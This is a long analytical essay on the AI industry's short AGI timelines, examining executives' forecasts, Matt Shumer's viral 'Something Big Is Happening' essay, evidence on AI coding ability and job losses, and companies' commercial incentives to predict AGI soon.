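# Fast AGI Timelines from the AI Industry: A Reason to Prepare or a Reason to Doubt?

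## What do AI companies say about AGI, and what does "prepare" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The companies trying to build it include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Their leaders say AGI is at most a few years away, and some executives say it is already here. If they are right, a student who starts a degree this year could graduate when software already does much of the work they trained for. Some people in the industry therefore urge the public to prepare at once, as the entrepreneur Matt Shumer did in a widely shared 2026 essay.

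Critics reply that this is hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract money, attention or influence. Their suspicion is understandable, because the people with the shortest forecasts also sell AI, and Anthropic has just gone public, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But hype need not be dishonest, since an engineer who spends every day with the newest model may overrate it in good faith.

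### Where the bar lies

There is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous AI that outdoes people at most economically valuable work, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). A system could meet that standard and still fail at a large minority of jobs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seems to ask for less. According to R&D World, he expects AGI "within the next couple years" in a "jagged" form, superhuman at some tasks but still prone to failing at some simple ones. At a minimum, he expects it to handle almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer, which leaves out physical work such as nursing and plumbing.

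Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a more demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes how he illustrates the leap he expects. He asks whether an AI that had only the knowledge available in 1901 could arrive at Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Hardly any human could, so a machine might do most office work and still fall well short of his definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, uses a less demanding one. He announced that AGI had been achieved, but according to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral for a while and then dies away. He put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero.

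Part of the trouble with the term "AGI" is that it mixes two scales, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*: how many kinds of task a system can take on, and how well it performs them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares only about generality can say that AGI already exists, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford did in 2023. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before businesses adopted the term, still doesn't apply it to today's far stronger systems, because he thinks a truly intelligent machine should not need to read the whole internet first.

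So when two executives give different years for AGI, they may still agree about the technology. Brockman and Hassabis could accept the same description of what machines can do in 2028, and one could call those machines AGI while the other waited for an AI Einstein. "Superintelligence", which used to mean AI far beyond the best human minds, has become an even looser term. Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which might extend the word to software as simple as a spam filter.

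### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. The most useful timelines give a set of probabilities, such as the chances that AGI arrives by 2028, by 2035, or never. People often report only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out much of the forecast.

Two hypothetical forecasters could both give 2034 as their median year for AGI and still imply different plans. The first puts the chance of AGI at 5% by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2040. The second thinks present methods will either work soon or stall, and so puts it at 30% by the end of 2028 and only 65% by 2060. If the second is right, someone choosing a two-year course in 2026 faces six times the risk of AGI by the end of 2028, and someone planning a pension has far more reason to expect a world without it.

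Company leaders usually give a range for when AGI will arrive, rarely a median, let alone a distribution. Hassabis's range has moved quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his later estimates: "very likely" within five years in April 2026; three to five years, give or take one, in June; and two to three years in October. Over those ten months the near end of his range moved about two years earlier, from late 2030 to late 2028, and the far end about six years earlier, from 2035 to 2029, so most of the change came from dropping the slower scenarios.

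Hassabis may still think AGI could arrive later than "two to three years" from now, but the range doesn't settle this because it comes without a probability. He might put 90% of his confidence in it, or only half. His April wording was vaguer about the date but more informative, since "very likely" is at least a rough probability. There is some reason to suspect that he still allows for a slower path. In the same month, according to Tom's Guide, he listed problems that researchers still had to solve, including learning continuously from experience, memory, and reasoning without basic mistakes.

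OpenAI's executives have given percentages for progress toward AGI, not for the probability of reaching it. Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there", and in August 2026 Mark Chen, who leads research at the company, estimated that OpenAI had covered about 80% of the way. Infobae rightly points out that no scale exists for measuring this progress. The figures also don't imply a date, because the last fifth of a hard problem can take longer than everything before it.

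### The forecasts on record

Heath (2026) interviewed OpenAI's leaders for TIME in *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a date. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, sets out his own expectation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He prefers the term "powerful AI", which he also describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Elon Musk has recently given two dates. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, reprints a post containing one of them in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Jin (2026) reported the other for the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*.

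| Who | Date | What he predicts | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 26 August 2026 | OpenAI will have a system that he would consider AGI | End of 2026 | Infobae |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" is likely, if scaling laws continue to hold | One to two years, so mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Amodei |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 21 October 2026 | AI with human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, so 2028 or 2029 | Exame |
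| Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX | 31 August 2026 | AI does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | Marcus |
| Elon Musk, xAI and SpaceX | Reported 23 September 2026 | AI surpasses people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Jin |

Altman's forecast falls due first. He predicts that OpenAI will have something he will consider AGI, so he would also be the judge of whether his forecast came true. Amodei says only what is likely if scaling laws last another year or two. These laws are the observed regularities by which AI models improve as developers apply more computing power to them. Marcus, whom R&D World quotes on this, objects that such laws are empirical observations, like the long run of improvement in computer chips known as Moore's Law, and can stop holding. Musk's two dates are close together, but they are for different claims. His August post expressly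 excluded anything that requires shaping atoms, and three weeks later his claim covered all fields.

Three of the four have spoken again since October, but none gave a new date for AGI. On 10 November Amodei said he thought cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. He made the remark in a video that Anthropic produced for investors ahead of its share sale, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. On 22 November Musk declared that superintelligence had already arrived, after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a celebrated open problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that Musk named no system that had reached that level, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that this superintelligence still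 could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. On 1 December Altman told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*. He also said that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, though it is hard to see what outcome would prove that prediction wrong.

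Huang is the best-known executive to object to this kind of talk, but he disputes the alarm and does not think AGI is far away. In September 2026 he called predictions of AI doom "hurtful" and said there had been enough of them, according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*. He has also dismissed talk of the "singularity", the supposed point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Yet he announced twice in 2026 that AGI had arrived, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

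### Three questions in one

Suppose a roofer, who makes his living from repairs, tells a homeowner that her roof will leak this winter. She needs to find out whether he believes it, whether the roof will leak, and whether the repair is worth the price.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others for her. The roofer may be short of money and tell every household on the street the same thing, and her roof may still leak. Or he may be honest but have misread a harmless stain. The repair can be worth buying even if the roof will probably hold, since 300 dollars is little to pay to guard against a one-in-five chance of 5,000 dollars' worth of damage. But if the patch he sells does not keep water out, it is a waste of money even if he is right about the leak.

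The argument over AGI constantly confuses these questions. People say "They are only saying it to raise money" as though it showed that the forecast was false, but that concerns sincerity, and "They really believe it" doesn't show that the forecast is true either. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040* cites a New York Times report that Amodei told a friend in 2007, well before he had a company to sell, that the singularity would come by 2040. That is decent evidence that he did not invent the idea for investors. It is weaker evidence that he is sincere about 2027 or 2028, because that is a different date, and it is no evidence that either date is right.

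According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. A listener may reasonably discount his tone for that reason, but his estimate could still be accurate. Musk's forecast can be judged without knowing his motives. In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any single human "probably around the end of next year", and, as Marcus notes, that did not come true by the end of 2025.

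Some claims that serve the speaker and cannot be checked at first turn out to be partly true. "Take our word for it," Altman said on 2 September 2026 in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), promising much more capable models soon. A day later OpenAI released one, GPT-6 Astra, and outsiders could begin to judge it. Ben Goertzel, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that Astra helps him get more done by working faster, but does nothing he could not do himself. OpenAI did deliver the new model Altman promised, but how "sobering" it is remains a matter of opinion.

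People who play down the danger can have interests too. When Huang attacked Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, Hinton responded by suggesting that Nvidia had a commercial interest in rapid AI development, as Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) reports. Hinton has a point about Nvidia, but a commercial interest doesn't show that Huang is wrong.

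### Who prepares, and for what

"Prepare", like "AGI", can mean many things. Personal preparation is what one person or household can do about skills, savings and career. Altman gave advice of this sort in his speech of 1 December, when he said that in 2027 anyone with a good idea who learns to work effectively with AI will be able to build astonishing things. He was speaking at a sales event, on a stage shared with the head of Amazon's cloud business, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the advice hardly depends on when AGI arrives, because people can find out in a week whether the present tools are useful in their jobs.

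Professional preparation is the responsibility of firms and whole occupations, which decide what software to adopt, whom to train and who is accountable for the result. In *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, Ingham (2026) responds to Musk's July 2026 prediction with the practical question of whether small British companies should adopt AI now or wait. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, would instead have business owners start by finding out what their systems can already do without supervision and what evidence would show that the systems were becoming too autonomous for their controls. Owners can do both without holding any view on AGI.

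Public preparation is what governments do through laws, safety rules, schools, unemployment insurance and the collection of statistics. The date matters more here because governments are slow. A worker can start saving today, but Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei fears that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to his country of geniuses in that time. He says that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have so far mostly asked for measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data on what AI does to jobs, and that these are not enough. Hassabis, whose own forecast is nearly as short, worries about legislating too early. He told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks carried by 澎湃新闻, that laws written before people understand the technology will almost certainly be the wrong ones, which he thinks is worse than having none.

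## What is the case for preparing now?

Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening" is the best-known argument that ordinary people should prepare for AI now. He posted it on his website on 9 February 2026 and then on X, where it drew more than 80 million views within days (Losey, *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think*, 2026). Shumer first wrote it for his parents. In QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), he says he had spent the Super Bowl weekend trying to explain developments in AI to them and found that most writing on the subject was "written for nerds by nerds".

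The essay came out when investors were already selling shares in finance and software companies whose products AI seemed ready to replace, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported. Some readers took it as a serious warning, while others dismissed it as an advertisement made of "AI-generated word salad", according to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*. Shumer had used AI to help write it. He had a chatbot interview him, spent over an hour on its first round of questions, and worked from the resulting file of opinions. He argued that an essay with millions of views was clearly good enough. That is a fair defence of the prose, but even 80 million readers don't show that the argument is sound.

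### The argument and the advice

Shumer writes as though he were talking to a relative, and he never lays out his reasoning in order. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI now does the technical work of Shumer's own job.
2. AI companies made their models good at coding first, and other work that people do on a screen will follow.
3. The models keep getting better, and quickly.
4. Most people have not noticed.
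5. People who learn to use AI early will have an advantage over people who wait.
6. So people should start preparing now.

Shumer (2026) cites his own working week as evidence that AI does his job. *Something big is happening in AI — and most people will be blindsided*, the shorter version that Fortune published, describes an ordinary Monday. He tells the AI in plain English what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours, and returns to finished software. In that time the AI has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed what did not work. When he tests the result, he says, "it's usually perfect".

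Shumer says coding came first because AI that writes code helps its makers build better AI. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* confirms that the companies see code as a fast route to AGI, and adds that they also want revenue from business software. Shumer told his interviewer that coding is about a year ahead of other fields. He said a model might be at "level 50" in code and level 20 in law, and its successor at 100 in code and 50 in law. These numbers are illustrative, and he offers no measurement of the lag.

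He bases his claim about the speed of improvement on data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete without help. According to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*, a Substack reply by someone who teaches executives and students to use AI, he extends METR's trend to days of independent work within a year, weeks within two and months within three. The arithmetic is about right. If AI can complete five-hour tasks now and that length doubles every seven months, it will reach two working days after one year and roughly a working month after three.

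Shumer then tells readers what to do:

- Pay about $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, and select the strongest model instead of the default.
- Use it on real work, starting with whatever takes the most time, and experiment for an hour a day for six months.
- Build up savings, be cautious about new debt and keep fixed expenses flexible.
- Lean towards work that AI will take longer to displace, such as work that depends on personal trust, physical presence or a professional licence.
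- Rethink the standard advice to children about good grades, a good college and a stable profession, and teach them to build things and keep learning.
- Start the book or the app that used to need too much money or technical skill.
- Get used to being a beginner, because today's tools will be obsolete in a year.

Some of this advice needs far more support than the rest. A subscription costs $240 a year and anyone can cancel it, but a family that steers a child away from a profession may not be able to undo the choice.

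### Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs

Even if AI can do most of what an accountant does, it doesn't follow that accountants will lose their jobs, or lose them soon. Shumer relies largely on a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to get from capability to job losses.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published that forecast on 28 May 2025, after an interview with Amodei. In the reporters' wording, AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". Amodei also said that companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. Morris (2025) reported the same day that he wanted consumers and lawmakers to prepare at once.

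Shumer repeats Amodei's forecast that AI "could" eliminate half of these jobs, but replaces "could" with "will". The difference is large, because a person can sensibly say that something could happen while thinking it has only a one-in-five chance. Amodei gave no probability. Shumer adds that many people in the industry think the forecast is conservative, but he names none of them.

Shumer also shortened the timetable. In his original text, which Kahn quotes in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers* (2026), he says that some people in the industry expect less than a year and that he thinks "less" is more likely. The Fortune version drops that judgment and has him expecting "more disruption, and soon", which is too vague to check.

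It is too early to check Amodei's forecast, which covers May 2026 to May 2030. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. This counts against the earliest part of the range but is only weak evidence about 2029. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026), Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei had softened his message by then, describing him as "changing the narrative".

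### The case from people who do not sell AI

The strongest argument for preparing now holds whether AGI is two years away or thirty. The Substack teacher rejects Shumer's forecasts but thinks his practical advice is the most valuable part of the essay, and that people can act on it without accepting his timeline. The tools are already useful and cheap, and people have to find out for themselves what the tools can do in their own jobs, because they can't learn that from a startup founder's demonstration.

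This writer sells no AI product, but he teaches people to use AI and gains when more of them want to learn, so Losey's agreement is useful. Losey has practised law for over 45 years and thinks Shumer exaggerates badly, yet he still tells lawyers to experiment every day, pay for good tools where appropriate and automate repetitive tasks. He also teaches AI, so he isn't wholly detached either. But both men could endorse the alarming forecast along with the advice, and they decline to.

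Their version justifies much less. It supports the subscription and the daily practice, but it gives no reason to avoid a mortgage or doubt the value of a degree. Those choices depend on how likely large job losses are within a few years, and both of them disagree with Shumer about that.

### Can AI do Shumer's job?

Readers cannot check Shumer's account of his Monday, so they have to decide how far to trust him. He is the co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes a writing assistant called HyperWrite, and he also invests in AI. He mentions the startup and the investing near the beginning of the essay, but he doesn't promote HyperWrite. He recommends Claude and ChatGPT, which many people also use for help with writing. He invites readers to follow him on X for advice on which model is best, so the essay brought him attention even if it didn't sell his software.

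His record gives a better reason for caution. On 5 September 2024 he released Reflection 70B, an AI model he described as a variant of Meta's Llama 3.1. He called it "the world's top open-source model" and published test scores to support the claim. Within days, outside evaluators tried to reproduce those scores and failed, according to VentureBeat (2024). Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, got significantly lower results. Some users found signs that their version was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer had also invested in Glaive, the company whose synthetic data he said he had used to train the model, and had not mentioned this at the release.

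Shumer blamed a fault in uploading the model. On 10 September he apologised for getting ahead of himself, and Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, admitted that he could not reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. One user on X accused Shumer of fraud. VentureBeat's account does not establish that, and he may have believed good news too readily. That would still matter here, because in 2024 he told the public that an AI system performed superbly and other people could not reproduce its performance. "Usually perfect" is a similar claim, made without even a test score.

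Shumer's word on how well the software works therefore deserves little weight. But his business and Reflection 70B don't affect the evidence that other people can check. METR's measurements don't depend on him, and anyone with $20 can give Claude a programming task.

In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Gary Marcus objects that Shumer gives no data to show that the latest systems can write whole complex apps without errors. He cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who often writes hopefully about AI but found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted the correct recordings of English sounds she had obtained for her app and replaced them with ones that were all subtly wrong. The Substack teacher loves Claude Code, but he counted three basic mistakes on the day he wrote his reply and says he is far from being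 able to walk away from it for four hours.

Yet Marcus also grants that something changed, and that people can leave the newest systems to work on their own more than before. The most useful support comes from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. A researcher there raised his estimates after several new models in a row did better than he expected, and titled his post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). This is close to what Shumer reports, but Shumer leaves out the qualifications "often" and "easy-to-verify".

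So a weaker form of the claim holds. In early 2026, AI could often complete large programming jobs when someone could easily check the result. Whether that amounts to doing a programmer's job depends on the job. Willison (2026) posted a developer's view that the hard part has always been understanding a system and deciding what should exist, rather than typing code. Shumer still makes those decisions when he describes the app he wants.

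### Does other work follow?

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thinks AI has succeeded at software largely because software is unusually easy to check. Very bad code won't run at all. Programmers also write unit tests, small automatic checks that each part of a program does what it should, and an AI can run these itself and try again when one fails. AI companies can use the same checks in training, rewarding a model each time its code passes, millions of times over, without a human marking the answers. Treatment plans and legal strategies have no unit tests, so AI companies pay firms such as Mercor to recruit doctors, lawyers and accountants to judge their models' answers, which is slow and expensive.

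Kahn wrote a book predicting that AI would transform knowledge work by 2029, and he still expects that. His explanation also accounts for why other fields lag behind coding, which Shumer attributes mainly to the companies' priorities. If priorities were the whole cause, other fields would catch up once the companies turned to them, but if the obstacle is checking the work, a field will catch up only as fast as someone finds an easy way to tell good work from bad.

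How easily people can check AI's work also determines how much harm its errors do. Marcus points out that the METR trend Shumer uses counts a task length as achieved when AI succeeds half the time. Suppose an office manager has a tool that succeeds on half her tasks. If she can see at a glance which attempts failed, she can rerun them, and three attempts will give her at least one good result seven times in eight, if the failures are independent. If she can't tell, she has to check everything herself or half of what she sends out will be wrong, which makes the tool nearly worthless to her.

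There is some evidence of progress outside software. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in fields from law to manufacturing, the best models of late 2025 matched human experts across a wide range of work. Kahn warns that the experts agreed with one another about the quality of the AI's answers only 71% of the time, and that OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with them only 66% of the time. His inference that an automatic check could be wrong in a third of cases goes too far, because disagreement between two experts about a memo doesn't show that the memo is bad, and the grader agreed with the experts almost as often as they agreed with one another. The disagreement does help explain why nobody can train a model on memos as easily as on code.

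Critics have challenged Shumer most on law. He wrote that by 2023 AI could pass the bar exam. Losey answers with a study by Eric Martinez, who found that GPT-4 scored at about the 15th percentile on the written sections among people who had passed. That score is low, but Shumer claimed only that AI could pass, and GPT-4 is an old model. Losey is more persuasive on invented citations. Shumer treats AI fabrication as a problem of the past, but the legal scholar Damien Charlotin has catalogued almost a thousand court decisions worldwide that deal with it. Losey also tested AI on legal reasoning himself, but he did so in 2025, before the models that impressed Shumer, so his tests can't establish how those models perform.

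In *Love It If We Made It*, Siegler describes asking Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models Shumer praises, to study Siegler's earlier columns and answer Shumer in the same style. He thought the result was "pretty good", with some sound counterarguments, though not quite in his voice. This is only one column, and Siegler admits he is a biased judge, but it suggests that the progress extends beyond code.

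This evidence makes Shumer's second premise plausible for work where someone can check the output quickly, and doubtful for other work. The premise also applies to fewer people than his essay addresses. In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan considered his own friends and found little for them to act on. A surgeon might get a better price on his booking software, but his patients still want him to operate, and parents aren't ready to leave their children with a humanoid robot instead of a teacher.

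### Will it keep improving, and does it pay to be early?

Marcus's two complaints about the METR trend, the 50% bar and the restriction to software, show that Shumer overstated what AI could do in February 2026. They are weaker objections to the claim that AI is improving quickly. A stricter bar would lower every point on the curve, but if the points still rose at the same pace, AI would reach any given level only slightly later. The Substack teacher's objection is harder to answer. Exponential curves can bend when they run into physical, economic or regulatory limits, and Shumer presents one scenario as though it were the only one. In February 2026 it was safe to assume another year of progress, but his forecast of months-long projects by 2029 depends on three years of it.

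Shumer's claim that most people haven't noticed was probably true when he made it. Coogan agrees that many people still judge AI by pictures of hands with six fingers and other faults of older models. Shumer says this is because they use free versions, which he says are more than a year behind the paid ones. But he has no survey to support his promise that six months of practice will put a reader ahead of 99% of the people around them, and the promise presumably became less true once tens of millions of people had seen the essay.

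Shumer's case for starting early rests on the example of an employee who tells a meeting that she used AI to do three days of analysis in an hour. He admits that the advantage disappears once everyone catches on, and other parts of his essay suggest that this won't take long. He says the tools respond to plain English, which makes them easy for latecomers to learn, and that the workflows people build now will need rebuilding. He also says that AI improves at whatever people retrain for. If so, it should also improve at what expert users do. The faster AI progresses, the sooner a head start loses its value. Early users do gain something, but he gives no evidence that the gain lasts.

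### From capability to lost jobs

The weakest inference in Shumer's essay is from what AI can do to who will lose a job. He gives a mechanism and some test results to support the inference that AI's progress in coding will extend to other work. But for job losses, he offers Amodei's forecast, with "could" changed to "will", and a remark that the effects will take some time to ripple through the economy. He doesn't say how much time, which a reader deciding about a career needs to know.

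In between, a firm has to connect the AI to its data, and Kahn reports that many large organisations have no good way to link their systems or to audit what an AI does with them. Someone also has to check the work, which gets harder as errors become rarer because reviewers stop paying attention. And someone has to accept the blame for mistakes. Losey notes that a lawyer who signs a motion risks their reputation, licence and career on every word, whereas software can't be disbarred. The Substack teacher gives the example of radiology, where employment has grown even though people have expected AI to replace radiologists for nearly a decade.

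Shumer anticipated part of this. He lists roles where a person must sign off or stand in a courtroom as safer work, though he thinks such requirements will only delay AI's effect on those jobs. The requirements also protect some workers more than others. A law firm that needs a partner to sign a motion may not need five junior lawyers to draft it. Amodei's forecast concerns entry-level jobs, so the need for accountability is a weaker objection to it than to a claim that whole professions will vanish.

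Other critics appeal to history. Kahn cites Connor Boyack, who runs a policy institute in Utah and argues that past technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. Shumer replies that displaced factory workers could retrain for office jobs, whereas AI substitutes for thinking in general and leaves displaced workers no similar alternative. His reply depends on AI improving at everything at once. That is a stronger version of the disputed premise about coding and other work, so the reply can't be more certain than that premise.

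People can also lose jobs before AI can do them. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) describes chief executives who were acting on the expectation of capable AI, some of whom had already had to backtrack. An employee can be laid off because a manager believes the forecast, even if the forecast is false. This is a reason to keep some savings even if Shumer is wrong about the technology.

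### Is fear the wrong response?

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026) accept that AI can do long and complex tasks at record speed, but they object to how Shumer interprets this and call his tone irresponsible. They think comparing AI to a pandemic pushes legislators to restrict the technology and makes people defensive, so that they miss opportunities. They would have preferred him to promote a legal "right to compute" like Montana's, a tax credit for AI training at work, and school choice for families whose schools are hostile to AI.

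Chilson and Frazier are both affiliated with the Abundance Institute, and their proposals would mean fewer limits on AI. Their account of Shumer is also a little unfair. He tells readers to begin "not with fear, but with curiosity", and most of his advice is to use AI more, which Chilson and Frazier also want. Their complaint about his opening is stronger, because beginning with Covid is likely to frighten people.

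They also accuse him of contradicting himself, because he says that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and then describes building apps from a few sentences, as anyone could. Both can be true, since a small group can control how the models develop while millions of people use them. The same tool can also help one person and cost another their income. One of Chilson and Frazier's examples is Georgia Fort, an independent journalist who uses ChatGPT to format her newsletters and edit her videos, and spends the ten hours she saves on investigations. This helps Fort and her readers, but a freelance video editor might once have been paid for some of those hours.

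## What do AI companies gain and lose by saying that AGI is near?

An AI company that persuades people AGI is near can find it easier to raise money, hire researchers, win customers and influence lawmakers. That gives it a motive to exaggerate, though a company that sincerely expected AGI in 2028 would gain the same advantages. But talk of powerful AI may also frighten customers, and lawmakers may act on warnings about its dangers. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A company that has spent years describing the danger will find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

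### Investors and recruits

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the promise of AGI is central to how AI firms pitch to investors. It cites Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Investors valued it at $30 billion in March 2025, less than a year after he left OpenAI. It had nothing to sell, so they can only have been paying for what they thought his team would build.

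Anthropic's case is less clear because its sales are large. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, so an investor could expect fast growth without any view on AGI. But when its shares began trading in November, investors valued it at about $2 trillion, nearly 30 times its annualized revenue for the latest quarter. The belief that AI will soon do much of the world's office work helps justify such a price.

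Anthropic also has a lot to lose if that belief is wrong. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the latest rate. Because these commitments could ruin Anthropic if demand stops growing, they are some evidence that its leaders expect growth to continue. But Anthropic also needs investors to stay optimistic so that it can meet them.

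OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, then its largest backer, once counted AGI as achieved when AI could create $100 billion in profits, according to a December 2024 TechCrunch report that AI Now cites. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end at AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft wanted a definition that OpenAI, which was losing billions, could not meet soon. In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms under which much less money depended on declaring AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel agreed.

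Critics often cite the profit test to show that AGI is a commercial idea. The test was a poor measure of intelligence, because it would have failed a model that cured a disease but earned nothing, and a model that was only good at selling advertisements could have passed. But it gave OpenAI no reward for saying that AGI was *near*, since a forecast of AGI by 2027 would have changed nothing in the contract.

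Short timelines also help with hiring, since many of the people who can build these systems worry about them. According to *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, from the Greek business site newmoney, Anthropic's founders tell investors that the company's mission of developing AI responsibly is a competitive advantage that attracts talented staff, and that drifting away from it is a business risk. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses OpenAI of having used its nonprofit structure to hire idealists, and Anthropic of now doing so by saying what effective altruists and rationalists, two communities concerned about AI risk, want to hear. Both sides agree that the mission attracts staff, though it would attract fewer if people expected AGI in 2080.

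### Customers and lawmakers

Companies can also sell software by making customers afraid of being left behind. In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a conference of the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, that people would lose their jobs to someone who uses AI, not to AI itself. This gives an office manager a reason to buy AI tools this year, even without any mention of AGI. A short AGI timeline makes the fear stronger. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes how hype makes an opportunity seem to be closing fast, so that people spend before they can check what they are buying.

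It is hard to tell how much of the industry's revenue comes from this fear. Anthropic reports that its existing customers now spend about nine times as much as they did before. People who have used a product for months and then buy more of it presumably find it useful. But Anthropic also warns investors that its growth may reflect an early phase of adoption and could slow or stop, as it would if many firms were buying mainly to keep up with competitors.

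AI Now argues that waiting for AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while today's systems already affect their citizens. A legislature that spends its session on runaway superintelligence may never address software that wrongly denies benefit claims. Some rules against future dangers also help particular companies now. Amodei supports limits on chip exports, and AI Now points out that fear of powerful AI in Chinese hands has contributed to increasingly aggressive export controls. Those controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do Anthropic very little harm, though Amodei may also favour them for national security reasons.

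Anthropic's record on rules that would bind it doesn't fit well with the theory that it talks about future dangers to get rules about them instead of rules about present ones. Samin says the company lobbied against making safety policies mandatory and mostly did not support SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic harm from the largest models. That is a little harsh, because after amendments Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays further accusations, including that Anthropic opposed independent agencies and any enforcement before harm occurs. But these rules were mostly about future harms, so if the theory were right, Anthropic had little reason to resist them. The critics' evidence fits better with a simpler motive, that Anthropic wanted a reputation for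 caution and few binding rules of any kind.

### Theories of AGI hype

Several critics think the term "AGI" is useful because it is vague. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term that covers technologies with little in common. "AGI" covers even more, because it includes machines that nobody has built. A salesman can point to a chatbot that writes good code and suggest that it is an early version of a machine that could run the customer's company, which may be true but needs evidence.

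Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the excitement lasts because the promises are vague. Ordinary hype often ends in disappointment when the product arrives. What he calls "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so nobody can check the promise and the investment keeps coming. Vagueness also helps the promise survive failures, because backers can change what they expect of the technology, whereas a narrowly defined technology such as insulin has trouble recovering if it doesn't work. He thinks venture capital sustains deep hype, because investors who fund companies that aren't yet profitable need a story about the future that is big enough to justify the money.

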